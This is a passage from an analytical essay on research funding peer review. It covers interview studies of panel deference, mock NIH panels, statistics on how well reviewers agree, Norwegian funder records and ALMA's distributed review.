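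Panelists also volunteered their own possible biases. One historian's favourite proposal came from a student who had quoted him at length, so he stayed out of the discussion. Another panelist calculated his average scores before the meeting, found that he had marked anthropology and history lower than other subjects, and told the group. Such admissions are more convincing than a general promise to be fair because they go against the panelist's own interests.

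Funders and program officers helped build this trust. One program avoided members from the most powerful universities because it wanted people outside the applicants' networks. Some officers started meetings with the easiest decisions so that members could see one another being reasonable before they reached the difficult middle of the list.

Not every specialist was in a position to be generous to other fields. One historian said he could be a little hard on his own field because history always did well. Philosophy usually received few awards, and other panelists described two philosophers as very eager to see it among the winners. Lamont and colleagues could not tell whether people criticised their own fields because they knew more about them or because they wanted to look fair, but suspected some of both.

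A panelist's age, race, gender and the prestige of their university also affected how much weight their opinion carried. Panelists who seemed to defer to a colleague's knowledge may therefore sometimes have been deferring to status, and the interviews do not show which.

### When members understood and when they trusted

A panelist understands a judgement, as the term is used here, if they can follow the reason for it and could have rejected that reason themselves. By this test, the anthropologist who judged the political scientist's fieldwork was using her own understanding. The panelists who learned from a historian why an unexplained research strategy made sense were also using their own understanding, if they followed the explanation rather than simply accepting it.

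At the other extreme, an anthropologist said that she could not tell good philosophy proposals from bad ones and always deferred to people who could, so she was trusting them with almost no understanding of her own. The historian who gave way over the eleven Russian books falls in between. She understood why existing books would make a proposal less original, but she had to trust her colleague that they existed and covered the same ground.

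The interviews suggest that judgements of originality usually depend on trust, because an outside reviewer can't easily tell what literature a proposal has left out. One professor of English gave high marks to proposals that sounded exciting in unfamiliar fields, then heard another panelist say they weren't original. Outside reviewers have a better chance of understanding the research plan, because it is on the page and someone can explain it. But the argument over "measure" shows that even a plan can mislead a reader who doesn't know the field's language.

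Panelists tried to distinguish real command of another discipline from borrowed vocabulary. An English professor praised an applicant for applying her theories in depth instead of dropping the names of well-known theorists. This kind of check works best when many people know the theory. Another English scholar said his colleagues could tell whether he was using the philosopher Michel Foucault properly, but nobody else knew the government records he had studied. He worried that colleagues would be impressed by what he did with those records and unable to tell him if he had misread them.

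Panelists who lacked the technical knowledge to judge a proposal often relied on personal taste and said so openly. An anthropologist said she supported a proposal about songbirds because she had just come back from watching some, and a former tennis player liked a proposal about sport. (The researchers changed such topics to disguise the people involved.) The other panelists didn't consider this unfair, because an outsider's taste didn't help the outsider's own discipline. For an applicant, however, losing because of panelists' tastes is not much better than losing because of a rivalry.

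These examples show that all three kinds of judgement occurred, but not how often, because the researchers chose quotations to illustrate the customs and nobody recorded the reason for each vote. The interviews also can't show exactly how far scores moved when a colleague spoke. Later researchers measured this with mock panels.

### Panels in Finland and Australia

In *Opening the black box of evaluation* (2011), Lamont and Katri Huutoniemi compared the American panels with four that Huutoniemi had studied at the Academy of Finland, a research funder. The Finnish panels covered social sciences, environment and society, environmental sciences, and environmental ecology. They ranged from groups of specialists in one discipline to mixtures of generalists.

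Lamont and Guetzkow report that members deferred to one another less on single-discipline panels. Several members knew enough to judge the same proposal, so it was harder for any one of them to convince the rest when they disagreed.

Generalists also showed less respect for disciplinary sovereignty, as did panels on subjects of wide interest, such as environment and society. Their members relied more openly on general arguments and intuition. Deference therefore doesn't always increase when a panel has fewer specialists. Members of a mixed panel can defer only if one of them is a recognised expert on the topic, and they may feel entitled to an opinion on pollution and society but not on medieval philosophy.

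Panel members traded votes less often when they rated each proposal separately than when they had to rank proposals against each other. They also traded votes less when the panel only advised the funder. Science panels cared more about consistent criteria and keeping personal taste out of decisions, while methodological pluralism was more prominent in the humanities and social sciences. Lamont and Guetzkow compare the science panels to a court, where members present a case to a jury, and the humanities and social science panels to a democratic debate.

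The two sets of panels differed in country, subject, membership and voting method, so the comparison can't show which difference had which effect. Lamont and Guetzkow call the analysis exploratory, which seems right. The part about overlapping expertise is the most convincing because there is a simple reason to expect it.

The customs may also depend on a shared academic culture. Lamont told University Affairs (*Peering behind the curtain of peer review*) that her findings should apply to Canada, where universities have similar ideas about evaluation. Lamont and colleagues mention signs that French academics trust the fairness of review less than Americans do. According to *Peer review across borders* (2025), international panels bring in more perspectives, but their reviewers may agree less and find it harder to develop informal norms.

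Interviews in Australia show what happens when panel members have to lead the discussion of work outside their field. Coveney, Herbert and colleagues (2017), in *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'*, studied two seven-member panels, one in basic science and one in public health. The panels were testing a simpler way to review proposals submitted to the National Health and Medical Research Council, Australia's main funder of medical research. Each member acted as spokesperson for five or six proposals, presenting them to the group. The researchers invited all 14 members and two observers to talk about the trial and their experience on the council's real panels.

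Panel members relied heavily on the spokesperson who presented each proposal, but one public health researcher admitted to not being an expert on any of the six she or he had presented. A basic scientist called it "a bit of a myth" that six or seven reviewers produce independent scores, since members defer to a spokesperson who knows the subject. Another said a proposal had almost no chance if its spokesperson was lukewarm.

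Panel members handled proposals outside their expertise in different ways. On an earlier panel, one basic scientist had refused to score a proposal because any score would only have copied the lead reviewer's. The scientist trusted that reviewer, but thought that even a week of reading would not be enough to judge the proposal independently. This was unusually careful, and a missing score at least shows how few people could judge the proposal.

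The public health panel was more willing to review unfamiliar work. One member did not understand some proposals at first, then noticed that colleagues skipped the background and went straight to what the applicants planned to do, how they would do it and what they expected to find. This is a sensible way for an outside reviewer to understand part of a proposal, though someone else has to judge its originality. It probably works better in public health, where many projects share methods, than in a laboratory science, where the method may be the unfamiliar part.

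Panelists sometimes deferred reluctantly. One basic scientist liked a proposal, but another member opposed it and repeatedly claimed to be an expert in the area, and the first felt there was no real choice but to take that opinion more seriously. The basic science panel also had a bad personal conflict, in which people laid down rules for disciplines they didn't work in. Members were choosing between strong personalities as well as between arguments. The public health panel was friendlier, but there was only one panel of each kind, so the difference may have come from the individuals rather than their fields.

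The Australian researchers also complained about rules on conflicts of interest. On the real panels, a member with ties to an applicant had to leave the room, which in a small field could remove everyone who understood the proposal. The American historian who stayed silent about a student he had helped faced the same problem.

### Whether a fair panel chooses well

The main criticism of Lamont's study is that panelists' belief in fairness does not show that they made the right choices. The panelists who said that the panels had found the best proposals had picked those proposals themselves. The team didn't interview rejected applicants or compare what the winners and losers later achieved, so the study provides no evidence on whether the panels' choices predicted later achievement.

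Some of the customs could also make a decision feel fair to members without making it more accurate. If people keep quiet about fields they don't know, a panel will have fewer arguments and its members will probably leave happier, but the specialist is no more likely to be right. A specialist who criticises their own discipline may show that they don't favour it, yet still be prejudiced against a rival school within it. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this prejudice, because they don't know which of the specialist's opinions other specialists share.

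Lamont's answer is partly that she and her colleagues were asking a different question, namely how panelists come to see their decisions as legitimate. Mallard and colleagues say explicitly that they are not concerned with whether people should praise or deplore the truce between disciplines. This is a fair defence of the research, but the criticism still applies to anyone who wants to use the study as evidence that panels work. The interviews provide no support for Lamont and Huutoniemi's stronger claim that peer review obviously produces valid judgements.

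Lamont also rejects the idea of a neutral reviewer against whom one could measure others' bias. She and Guetzkow argue that reviewers always understand proposals through their training, emotions and social relationships, so researchers should study how these shape judgements instead of treating them as contamination. They are probably right that no reviewer is neutral, but some may still be better than others at recognising research that will succeed, and researchers can investigate this without assuming a neutral reviewer exists.

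In her book, Lamont adds that faith in peer review helps the system work. It may well do so, since people who expect a fair hearing have more reason to prepare carefully and respect the rules. But confidence can also keep the system running when its decisions are poor, so it is useful to have another way to check them.

The customs probably prevent some bad decisions. They make it harder for an economist to reject every history proposal for lacking a hypothesis, or for a panelist to push through a friend's application. They offer much less protection against a specialist who is honest but mistaken. Whether specialists deserve so much deference depends on how well they predict results. If the eleven Russian books had not addressed the applicant's question, the historian who gave way would not have known, and she would probably still have thought the decision fair.

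## Agreement and discussion in mock NIH panels

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison set up their own study sections to measure how far discussion moves scores. They gave the sections the same applications and filmed the meetings. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes the meetings, and a second paper from 2018 analyses the scores and critiques that reviewers wrote beforehand.

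The team asked cancer researchers for copies of applications they had sent to NIH for an R01, its standard grant for a single research project. A retired NIH official with long experience of running study sections chose 25 that fitted together. NIH had funded 16 of these at the first attempt and the other nine only after revision. For those nine, the team used the rejected first versions. The team replaced all the names with invented ones.

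The reviewers were cancer researchers who held R01 grants themselves. The 2017 paper reports 42 reviewers, on panels of 10, 12, 12 and 8, while the 2018 paper reports 43. The official assigned each reviewer six applications that suited their background. Each application had three readers, and the first was the one with the most relevant expertise. Readers wrote critiques and gave preliminary scores on NIH's nine-point scale, where 1 is best. Each panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each. Three panels met in a hotel near Chicago, and the fourth met by video.

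No funding depended on the results, but 78% of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey afterwards called the meeting very similar or identical to a real one. The panels had the usual mixture of specialists and scientists working on related topics, so the study tests ordinary NIH reviewing more than reviewing by complete outsiders.

### No agreement before the meetings

For the 2018 paper, the team used 83 of the scores that reviewers gave before meeting, about three for each application. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) reports that the resulting ICC was exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. This means that two reviewers of the same application agreed no better than two reviewers of different applications.

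The team traced part of the disagreement to how reviewers turn criticisms into scores. In an invented example, two reviewers each list four weaknesses in a study of tumour growth. One thinks four weaknesses are normal for a good application and gives it a 2, while the other considers them serious and gives it a 5. One of the researchers, quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), said that people are internally consistent but that there is "no consistency in how different people translate the number of weaknesses into a score".

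Counting weaknesses is a crude way to summarize a review, since one fatal flaw can outweigh five small ones. Two reviewers who list the same number of weaknesses may also have found different problems.

Training should help if reviewers disagree because they use the scale differently, and it did in a study by Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), *Grant Peer Review*. Public health professors who first watched a short video about NIH's scale agreed more when scoring summary descriptions of proposals than those who had not. The video helped experienced reviewers as well as beginners. But the researchers knew the right score for each description, which nobody knows for a real application. Pier's team also found no agreement in the critiques themselves, so a clearer scale would probably remove only part of the disagreement.

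### Whether a pool of good applications explains the zero

Erosheva and colleagues object that the applications were too similar in quality. NIH eventually funded all 25 projects. Such a narrow range of quality can reduce the ICC to zero even if reviewers can easily tell good applications from bad ones.

In this invented example, two reviewers score each of six applications, with 1 as the best score:

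| Application | First score | Second score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| F | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Every score for A, B or C is better than every score for D, E or F, so these reviewers can clearly separate good from bad. With two scores per application, the usual estimate is

ICC = (between − within) ÷ (between + within)

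Here "within" is the variance of an application's two scores, averaged across applications, and "between" is twice the variance of the applications' mean scores. The two scores always differ by 2 points, so "within" is 2. The six means have a variance of 5.9, so "between" is 11.8. The ICC is 9.8 ÷ 13.8, or 0.71.

Now suppose a researcher can study only A, B and C, whose scores are unchanged. "Within" is still 2, but the means are now 2, 2 and 3, with a variance of 0.33, so "between" is 0.67. The formula gives −0.5. A share of the variation can't be negative, so statistical software normally reports zero.

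Erosheva and colleagues found the same pattern in preliminary scores for 2,076 real NIH applications of all levels of quality. The ICC was 0.34 for a single reviewer, and the average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.61. The estimated ICC reached exactly zero when they removed the worst-scoring 31% or so of applications. For 72 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the full-range figures were 0.37 and 0.64.

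This test is somewhat too likely to show zero agreement, because Erosheva and colleagues selected the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Selecting this way makes the chosen applications' average scores more alike than their true quality. The mock panels' applications, by contrast, had been reviewed by different people at the real NIH.

Erosheva and colleagues describe the mock panels' pool as roughly the top 18% of NIH applications. If NIH had picked that 18% using scores with a reliability of 0.61, a rough calculation suggests that new reviewers should still have reached an ICC of about 0.2, assuming that quality and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves. That is above 0.14, the upper end of the 2018 paper's interval. The pool was also more varied than a top 18%, since it included nine versions that NIH had rejected.

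The similar quality of the applications therefore probably explains much of the zero estimate, and the small number of reviewers may explain some of the rest. Erosheva and colleagues show that, with only two or three scores per application, the usual method can give an estimate of exactly zero when the true value is higher.

One possible objection to *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* is that NIH has little trouble rejecting bad applications and needs help choosing among good ones. The paper agrees that this choice matters, but NIH tells reviewers to score against the whole range of possible applications. The paper recommends separating the two tasks because reviewers might make finer distinctions if they had to compare only strong applications, though the existing scores can't show whether they would.

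Other evidence suggests that reviewers agree less about good applications than about poor ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measured how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application passed a hypothetical funding line. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

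### A larger test with 48 applications

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) uses a much larger experiment from the same university, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 applications from 12 areas of biomedical research. Half of the applications had won funding at the first attempt, with NIH scores from 14 to 27. The other half were rejected first versions of projects that NIH later funded. Most of these had scores from 27 to 57, and four had no score because NIH had not discussed them.

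Forscher and colleagues estimate that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of only 0.2, which implies an ICC of about 0.08 for one reviewer. They estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. An average of 26 people reviewed each application, so a shortage of reviewers can't explain the low agreement.

The contrast with 0.61 for the full range of NIH applications supports Erosheva and colleagues' objection, since this pool also lacked the really poor applications. But NIH had turned down half of the applications in the pool, and the applications' average scores were still very similar. Reviewers seem barely able to distinguish an application that is ready for funding from one that needs another round of revision.

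Each reviewer scored three applications, so the experiment could also show whether some reviewers were harsher on all of them. Forscher and colleagues found that some were, but most of the variation in scores came from neither the application nor the reviewer's general habits. Adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, though the reliability of three reviewers' scores was only 0.29. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have counted past grants and publications, which an outside reviewer can do as easily as a specialist.

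These 412 reviewers never met, and the conference call the experimenters had told them to expect did not take place. Their scores therefore cannot be used to measure the effect of discussion, which Pier and colleagues could study on film.

### What changed when the panels talked

Discussion brought the scores within each panel closer together. The highest and lowest scores from an application's three readers were about 1.9 points apart on average before the meetings and about 0.9 points apart afterwards. Pier and colleagues also measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement within panels averaged 0.09 for the readers' preliminary scores and 0.67 for the final votes of all members.

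Different panels' scores did not move closer together. The table lists four of the applications by the pseudonyms the team gave the applicants. The first number is the readers' average preliminary score multiplied by ten, and the second is the panel's final score.

| Application | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | 20 → 20 | 27 → 29 | 33 → 50 | 37 → not discussed |
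| Adamsson | 23 → 30 | 43 → not discussed | 47 → not discussed | 40 → not discussed |
| Foster | 27 → 42 | 30 → 38 | 27 → 29 | 33 → 45 |
| Henry | 27 → 52 | 27 → 36 | 33 → 35 | 23 → 33 |

The Abel application got the best final score in Panel 1 and the worst in Panel 3, while Panel 4 never discussed it.

Pier and colleagues concluded that panels agree less with one another after discussion. Their main evidence is that the average gap between panels grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* quotes Pier as saying that collaboration "can actually make agreement worse, not better", which raises the question of whether reviewers should meet at all.

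This evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The figure of 0.7 also leaves out panels that had dropped an application because its preliminary scores were poor. If the published scores from those panels are included, the average gap before discussion is also about 1.3, although a gap across more panels tends to be larger anyway. The study is good evidence that discussion didn't bring the panels' scores closer together, but it doesn't settle whether discussion moved them further apart.

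Discussion may matter less where reviewers already agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European funding programme, found that experts' separate assessments agreed very closely with one another and with the score after a consensus meeting. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. Good proposals can all receive similar scores and still produce a low ICC, so high agreement in one study doesn't necessarily conflict with low reliability in another.

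### Challenges, scores and borrowed knowledge

To find out why panel members converged, Pier and colleagues looked for "score calibration talk," in which reviewers explain their scores or somebody challenges them. They found 71 instances, totaling 31 minutes across the four meetings. Only 15 were challenges, but panels with more challenges also changed more scores, with a correlation of 0.98 based on just eight data points. Reviewers' explanations of their own scores had almost no relation to the number of changes.

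A challenge could change a score quickly. In Panel 1, all three readers of the Molloy application announced a final score of 4. The chair, without adding any new fact about the research, remarked that four was a very high score when the discussion had raised "pretty serious concerns", and another member agreed. All three readers then changed their scores to 5, and the final panel score was 50. Another panel gave the same application 30.

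Some reviewers also used scores to send messages to applicants. A member of Panel 2 told one of the Foster application's readers that his summary sounded more like a 5 than the 4 he had given. He said he would give the application a 2 if the applicants fixed one weakness. "So you're encouraging them with a four, is that it?" she asked. He agreed, so a member who took the 4 only as a measure of quality would have misunderstood him.

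Pier and colleagues also describe a study section as a group with distributed expertise, in which people share what they know from their own specialties and adopt ideas from others.

The discussion of the Zhang application shows how this may work. The first reader, who had the most relevant expertise, had given it a 1, and the other two a 5 and a 3. After she described several strengths, the second reader improved his score from 5 to 3, mentioned her by name and said he had been too harsh. She moved from 1 to 2. It is unclear from the exchange whether he had understood the strengths himself or simply trusted her.

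The other three panels, which had different readers, all dropped the Zhang application without discussion. One knowledgeable supporter may have rescued a good project or persuaded her colleagues to overrate a weak one.

The study can't show how often members learned something they could use in their own judgement, because the team coded talk about scores and not talk about the science. Members who had not been assigned an application depended even more on its readers. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) write in *Laughter and the Chair* that each panelist's score is anchored to the scores the readers announce publicly.

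### Who changes a score without hearing a reason

Reviewers in a meeting may change their minds because of a good argument or to avoid a quarrel. In the working draft *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues report an experiment that removed both influences. They asked 277 researchers at American medical schools, most of them at Harvard-affiliated hospitals, to review 47 short proposals for a prize. Each proposal described a health problem that computing could help solve.

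Reviewers first scored a proposal from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). In most cases they then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, from "other reviewers" and could change their own score. The researchers had invented these scores and always made them better or worse than the reviewer's own. They described the other reviewers as either life scientists with research keywords like the reviewer's own or data science researchers. For comparison, 30 reviewers could change their scores without seeing anyone else's.

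None of the 30 changed their scores. Reviewers who saw the invented scores changed theirs in 47% of cases, nearly always by one point towards the invented ones. Including those who made no change, reviewers moved on average a little under a fifth of the way towards the middle of the invented range. They were cautious, but the invented scores contained no information about the proposals.

Reviewers changed 46% of their scores when the other reviewers were labeled as coming from a different discipline and 48% when they were labeled as coming from the same one, a difference well within chance. The changes therefore don't look like deference to knowledge. However, the labels were a weak test of deference to specialists. The proposals combined medicine with computing, so a reviewer could reasonably have thought that either group knew something useful, and neither label indicated that the group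 had worked on the exact topic.

The reviewer's own gender and citation record mattered more. Women changed their scores about 12 percentage points more often than men, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' confidence, self-rated expertise, academic rank and h-index. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Reviewers with an h-index of 54 changed their scores about 7 percentage points less often than those with an h-index of 20. After the same kind of adjustment, the difference was 5.5 points and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

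The invented reviewers had no names, titles or gender, so this isn't quite deference to status either. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that women and less-cited reviewers valued their own information as highly as other reviewers valued theirs, but assumed that the unseen reviewers were better than they were. The researchers did not measure those assumptions directly. Men and women spent similar amounts of time on their reviews, and their first scores were about equally far from those of other reviewers, so there was no obvious reason for women to trust themselves less.

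If real panels work the same way, members who defer to others more readily will have less influence on the final score, however much they know about the topic. Members of real panels also hear each other's arguments, which may give them better reasons to change their scores than an anonymous score can.

Reviewers who had given a proposal one of the two lowest scores rarely changed their minds. Those who had given it a middling score were about 36 percentage points more likely to change theirs. Erosheva and colleagues mention earlier studies in which panels' final scores also tended to be closer to the worst preliminary score than to the best. A determined critic may therefore have more influence than an equally determined supporter, regardless of which of them knows more about the research.

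## Whether specialists agree more, in the records of four Norwegian funders and a telescope

Pier's mock panels had only about 40 reviewers, too few to show whether those closest to a topic agree with one another more than other reviewers do. For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders: the Research Council of Norway, the Norwegian Cancer Society, the Kavli Trust and the Foundation Dam. About 6,000 reviewers wrote them between 2013 and 2024, scoring 28,573 applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

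The study is a registered report, meaning the researchers had their predictions and methods approved before they analysed the data. They predicted that reviewers whom funders picked for their knowledge of the subject would agree with each other more than panel members would, since panel members more often score applications outside their own field, but the picked reviewers agreed less.

### Disagreement measured in points

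The final analysis covered 89,284 reviews. Most of the others dropped out because an application had only one review of a particular type, which left nothing to compare it with. For each remaining review, Hesselberg and colleagues calculated

deviation = |reviewer's score − average score for that application|

If three reviewers give an application 4, 5 and 6, the average is 5 and the scores differ from it by 1, 0 and 1, for a mean deviation of 0.67. Complete agreement gives 0, and the largest possible mean is 3. The mean deviation across all the reviews was 0.570. If every application had two reviewers, their scores would typically be about 1.1 points apart.

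The researchers compared each reviewer only with others in the same role. External experts usually specialize in the application's topic. Depth reviewers are panel members with more responsibility for assessing the application in detail, and ordinary panel members read it less closely.

After adjustment for research area, year, grant size and the reviewers' ages and genders, external experts' scores deviated by 0.088 points more than those of depth reviewers, or about 15% of the mean (95% confidence interval roughly 0.06 to 0.12). The gap between external experts and ordinary panel members was smaller, at 0.056 points or about 10%, because external experts also review in depth, and in-depth reviewing of either kind was associated with 0.032 points less disagreement.

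These differences are small. For two reviewers, 0.088 points would widen a typical gap from 1.1 points to 1.3, though this was still the largest effect of any factor in the study. Panels with more reviewers of the same gender disagreed at most 2% less, and disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years.

Being an external expert is also only a rough indicator of knowing the topic. Nobody checked whether these reviewers had published on the subject of each application. All four funders try to match applications to reviewers' expertise, so some panel members must have been specialists too. An external expert on heart disease could know less about zebrafish hearts than a panel member who works on them. Such misclassification would normally make a real difference between the groups look smaller. But the two groups also reviewed in different ways, which could create a difference even if knowledge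 of the topic had no effect.

### How many reviewers would be enough

The study also gives the ICC, or reliability, of a single review at each funder.

| Funder | Mean deviation | Standard deviation of scores | ICC of one review | Reviews per application | Reliability of their average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Society | 0.66 | 1.11 | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
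| Kavli Trust | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Dam | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

The last column comes from the Spearman-Brown formula for averaging independent reviews. Solved for the number of reviews *n* needed to reach a reliability *R*, it becomes

*n* = [*R* ÷ (1 − *R*)] × [(1 − ICC) ÷ ICC]

Researchers often call a reliability of 0.75 "good". For that target, *R* ÷ (1 − *R*) is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. The Cancer Society would therefore need eight reviewers (*n* = 3 × 0.71 ÷ 0.29 = 7.3), and Dam would need 14 (*n* = 3 × 0.82 ÷ 0.18 = 13.7).

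Over five years, Dam used 50 reviewers for 1,735 applications, who wrote about 174 reviews each. With 14 reviewers per application, each would have had to write about 490.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that training reviewers or correcting for strict ones would do little to reduce disagreement. Adjusting every reviewer's scores for personal strictness would cut it by only about 1.5%. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for just 3% of the variation in how far scores deviated, so a reviewer who was far from other reviewers on one application was not much more likely to be far from them on the next. Forscher and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 48 NIH applications.

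The table also shows that disagreement in points and low reliability are different things. Dam's reviewers were the closest together but had the lowest ICC, because their scores covered such a narrow range that the applications barely differed. Kavli's reviewers were almost twice as far apart and had a higher ICC. (Kavli had only 12 reviewers, so its figures may reflect a few individuals.)

### Why external experts might disagree more

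Experts' scores may differ by more points because experts use more of the scale. In an invented example, two reviewers from outside the field give three applications scores of 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 4 and 5. Their mean deviation is only 0.5, but all three applications average 4.5, so the scores give no basis for choosing between them. Two specialists give the same applications 1 and 3, 3 and 5, and 5 and 7. Their mean deviation is twice as large, yet they rank the applications identically and their ICC is 0.6. Hesselberg and colleagues don't report a separate ICC for external experts, so their study can't rule out this explanation, and the greater disagreement in points isn't evidence that experts are less reliable.

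Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts notice more methodological and theoretical problems on which informed people can reasonably differ. One specialist may know that a technique failed in a similar tissue, while another knows of a recent fix. Two outside reviewers who have heard of neither the failure nor the fix would probably both give the technique an average mark.

Outside reviewers could also agree because they rely on the same surface features, such as a clear plan or a long list of publications. The 412 reviewers in Forscher's experiment agreed most about the investigator, which fits this explanation. If it is right, outsiders agree partly because of features that may have little to do with the science. Both this explanation and the previous one predict that outsiders will agree more, so the Norwegian data can't distinguish between them. That would require knowing whether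 specialists' or outsiders' scores better matched what the projects achieved.

Another possible explanation is that the review formats differ. Panel members may share instructions, examples and practice in using the scale, but the funders did not record all of this. Hesselberg and colleagues acknowledge that funders may also send their most complex applications to external experts.

The number of reviewers could matter as well. Each reviewer's score is included in the average it is compared with, so scores tend to fall closer to the average in smaller groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected deviation from the average is proportional to √((*n* − 1) ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of reviewers. It is therefore about 15% larger in groups of three than in groups of two, even if the reviewers are equally good. The researchers did not list group size among the factors they adjusted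 for. If external experts tended to work in threes and depth reviewers in pairs, group size alone could produce the whole difference. If external experts worked in smaller groups than depth reviewers, the real difference would be larger than the reported one.

Differences in format are probably the hardest explanation to rule out, because funders did not assign reviewers to roles at random. The result is still discouraging for a funder that expects specialists to make its scores more consistent. Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that reviewers' time and effort reduce disagreement more dependably than their subject knowledge does. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the benefit of in-depth reviewing was only 6% and comes from the same kind of observational comparison.

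### Earlier studies in Austria, Australia and the European Union

Hesselberg and colleagues compare their results with three earlier bodies of work, including Mutz and colleagues' analysis of 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund. That analysis found an ICC of 0.26 for a single review, in the middle of the Norwegian range. Reliability there depended mainly on research area and was higher in the humanities than in the biosciences. In Norway, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and natural sciences. The studies used different measures, and nearly all the Norwegian humanities applications went to one funder, so the contrast may reflect that funder's panels more than the humanities.

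Marsh and colleagues studied 10,023 ratings at the Australian Research Council and concluded that funding decisions there depended substantially on chance. They found no sign that reviewers of the same gender, age or academic rank agreed more with each other, whereas the Norwegian study found a slight effect for gender and age. In Australia, reviewers who rated many applications were stricter and more reliable than those who rated few. Seeber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 applications to European Union programmes and found that reviewers with experience of earlier calls in the same scheme disagreed less.

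The Australian and EU results are about experience of reviewing, not knowledge of the topic. A reviewer who has served on a scheme several times has learned what its scores mean and what a typical application looks like. This may be why panel members in Norway agreed more than external experts did, although the Norwegian team had no direct record of reviewing experience and used age instead. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* likewise found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed no more often about which applications to fund. These results show that topic knowledge doesn't reliably produce agreement, not that it is useless to a reviewer.

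### Applicants reviewing each other at ALMA

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio observatory in Chile, receives about 1,700 proposals a year and has room for roughly one in seven. Until 2019 it used panels of six to eight astronomers, who each read about 100 proposals and then met to discuss the better ones. By then it needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels.

In 2021 ALMA switched most proposals to distributed peer review, in which applicants judge each other's work. Every team must name one member to review ten proposals, and ALMA rejects the team's own proposal if that person doesn't finish. The reviewer ranks the ten from best to worst and writes comments. Reviewers can later read what others wrote about the same proposals and change their ranks, but they never meet. Each proposal gets ten reviews, and ALMA combines the ranks. About 1,000 people take part each year,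 including doctoral students with a mentor.

Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared distributed and panel review using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. They counted how often two reviewers who had read the same pair of proposals preferred the same one. Random choices would match half the time. ALMA's distributed reviewers agreed 56–57% of the time, as did its panel members before they met. After discussion, panel members agreed 63–71% of the time.

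This can be roughly converted into the correlation between two reviewers' opinions. If opinions follow bell curves, the chance that two reviewers prefer the same proposal is

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

where *r* is the correlation. Agreement of 56–57% implies that *r* is about 0.2, close to the Norwegian ICCs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten such reviews would have a reliability of about 0.7. ALMA gets near the usual threshold by using many reviewers, each of whom is no more reliable than a Norwegian one.

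Applicants see all ten ranks, and many have complained about the spread. About 26% of proposals received both a 1 and a 10. If reviewers had ranked at random, 41% would have, so reviewers did agree about quality, but only weakly. Carpenter and Corvillón simulated the same system using old panel scores. Scores given before the meetings produced nearly the same spread. With scores given after discussion, 17% of proposals still received both a 1 and a 10.

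Shared respect for famous applicants doesn't seem to explain much of the agreement among ALMA's reviewers. ALMA shuffled the order of applicants' names in 2019 and began hiding their identities fully in 2021. The most experienced applicants then lost much of their advantage in the rankings, so names had probably helped them. But reviewers agreed about as often without names as panel members had with them. ALMA changed the reviewers and the format at the same time, however, so those changes could have made up for any agreement lost by hiding names.

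### Reviewers who say they know little

ALMA asks reviewers whether each proposal is in their own field, or whether they have some knowledge of its subject, or little or none. In 2021 they reported little or no knowledge in about one review in ten. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) examines how these reviewers ranked the proposals.

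Reviewers who said a proposal was in their own field used all ten ranks about equally. Those with some knowledge of the field tended to give better ranks than average, much as Lamont's panelists described being generous to fields they didn't know. Reviewers with little or no knowledge gave worse ranks than average, and this pattern was the stronger of the two. An applicant who drew several of these reviewers was at a disadvantage, although having ten reviews per proposal reduced the effect.

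Measuring distance by keywords gave a different result. Before the round, most reviewers had listed keywords for their areas of expertise. In 799 cases, ALMA had to assign a proposal that matched none of the reviewer's keywords but was in the same or a similar category, and reviewers ranked these proposals better than average. Most of the reviewers who later said they had little or no knowledge had received proposals that matched their keywords.

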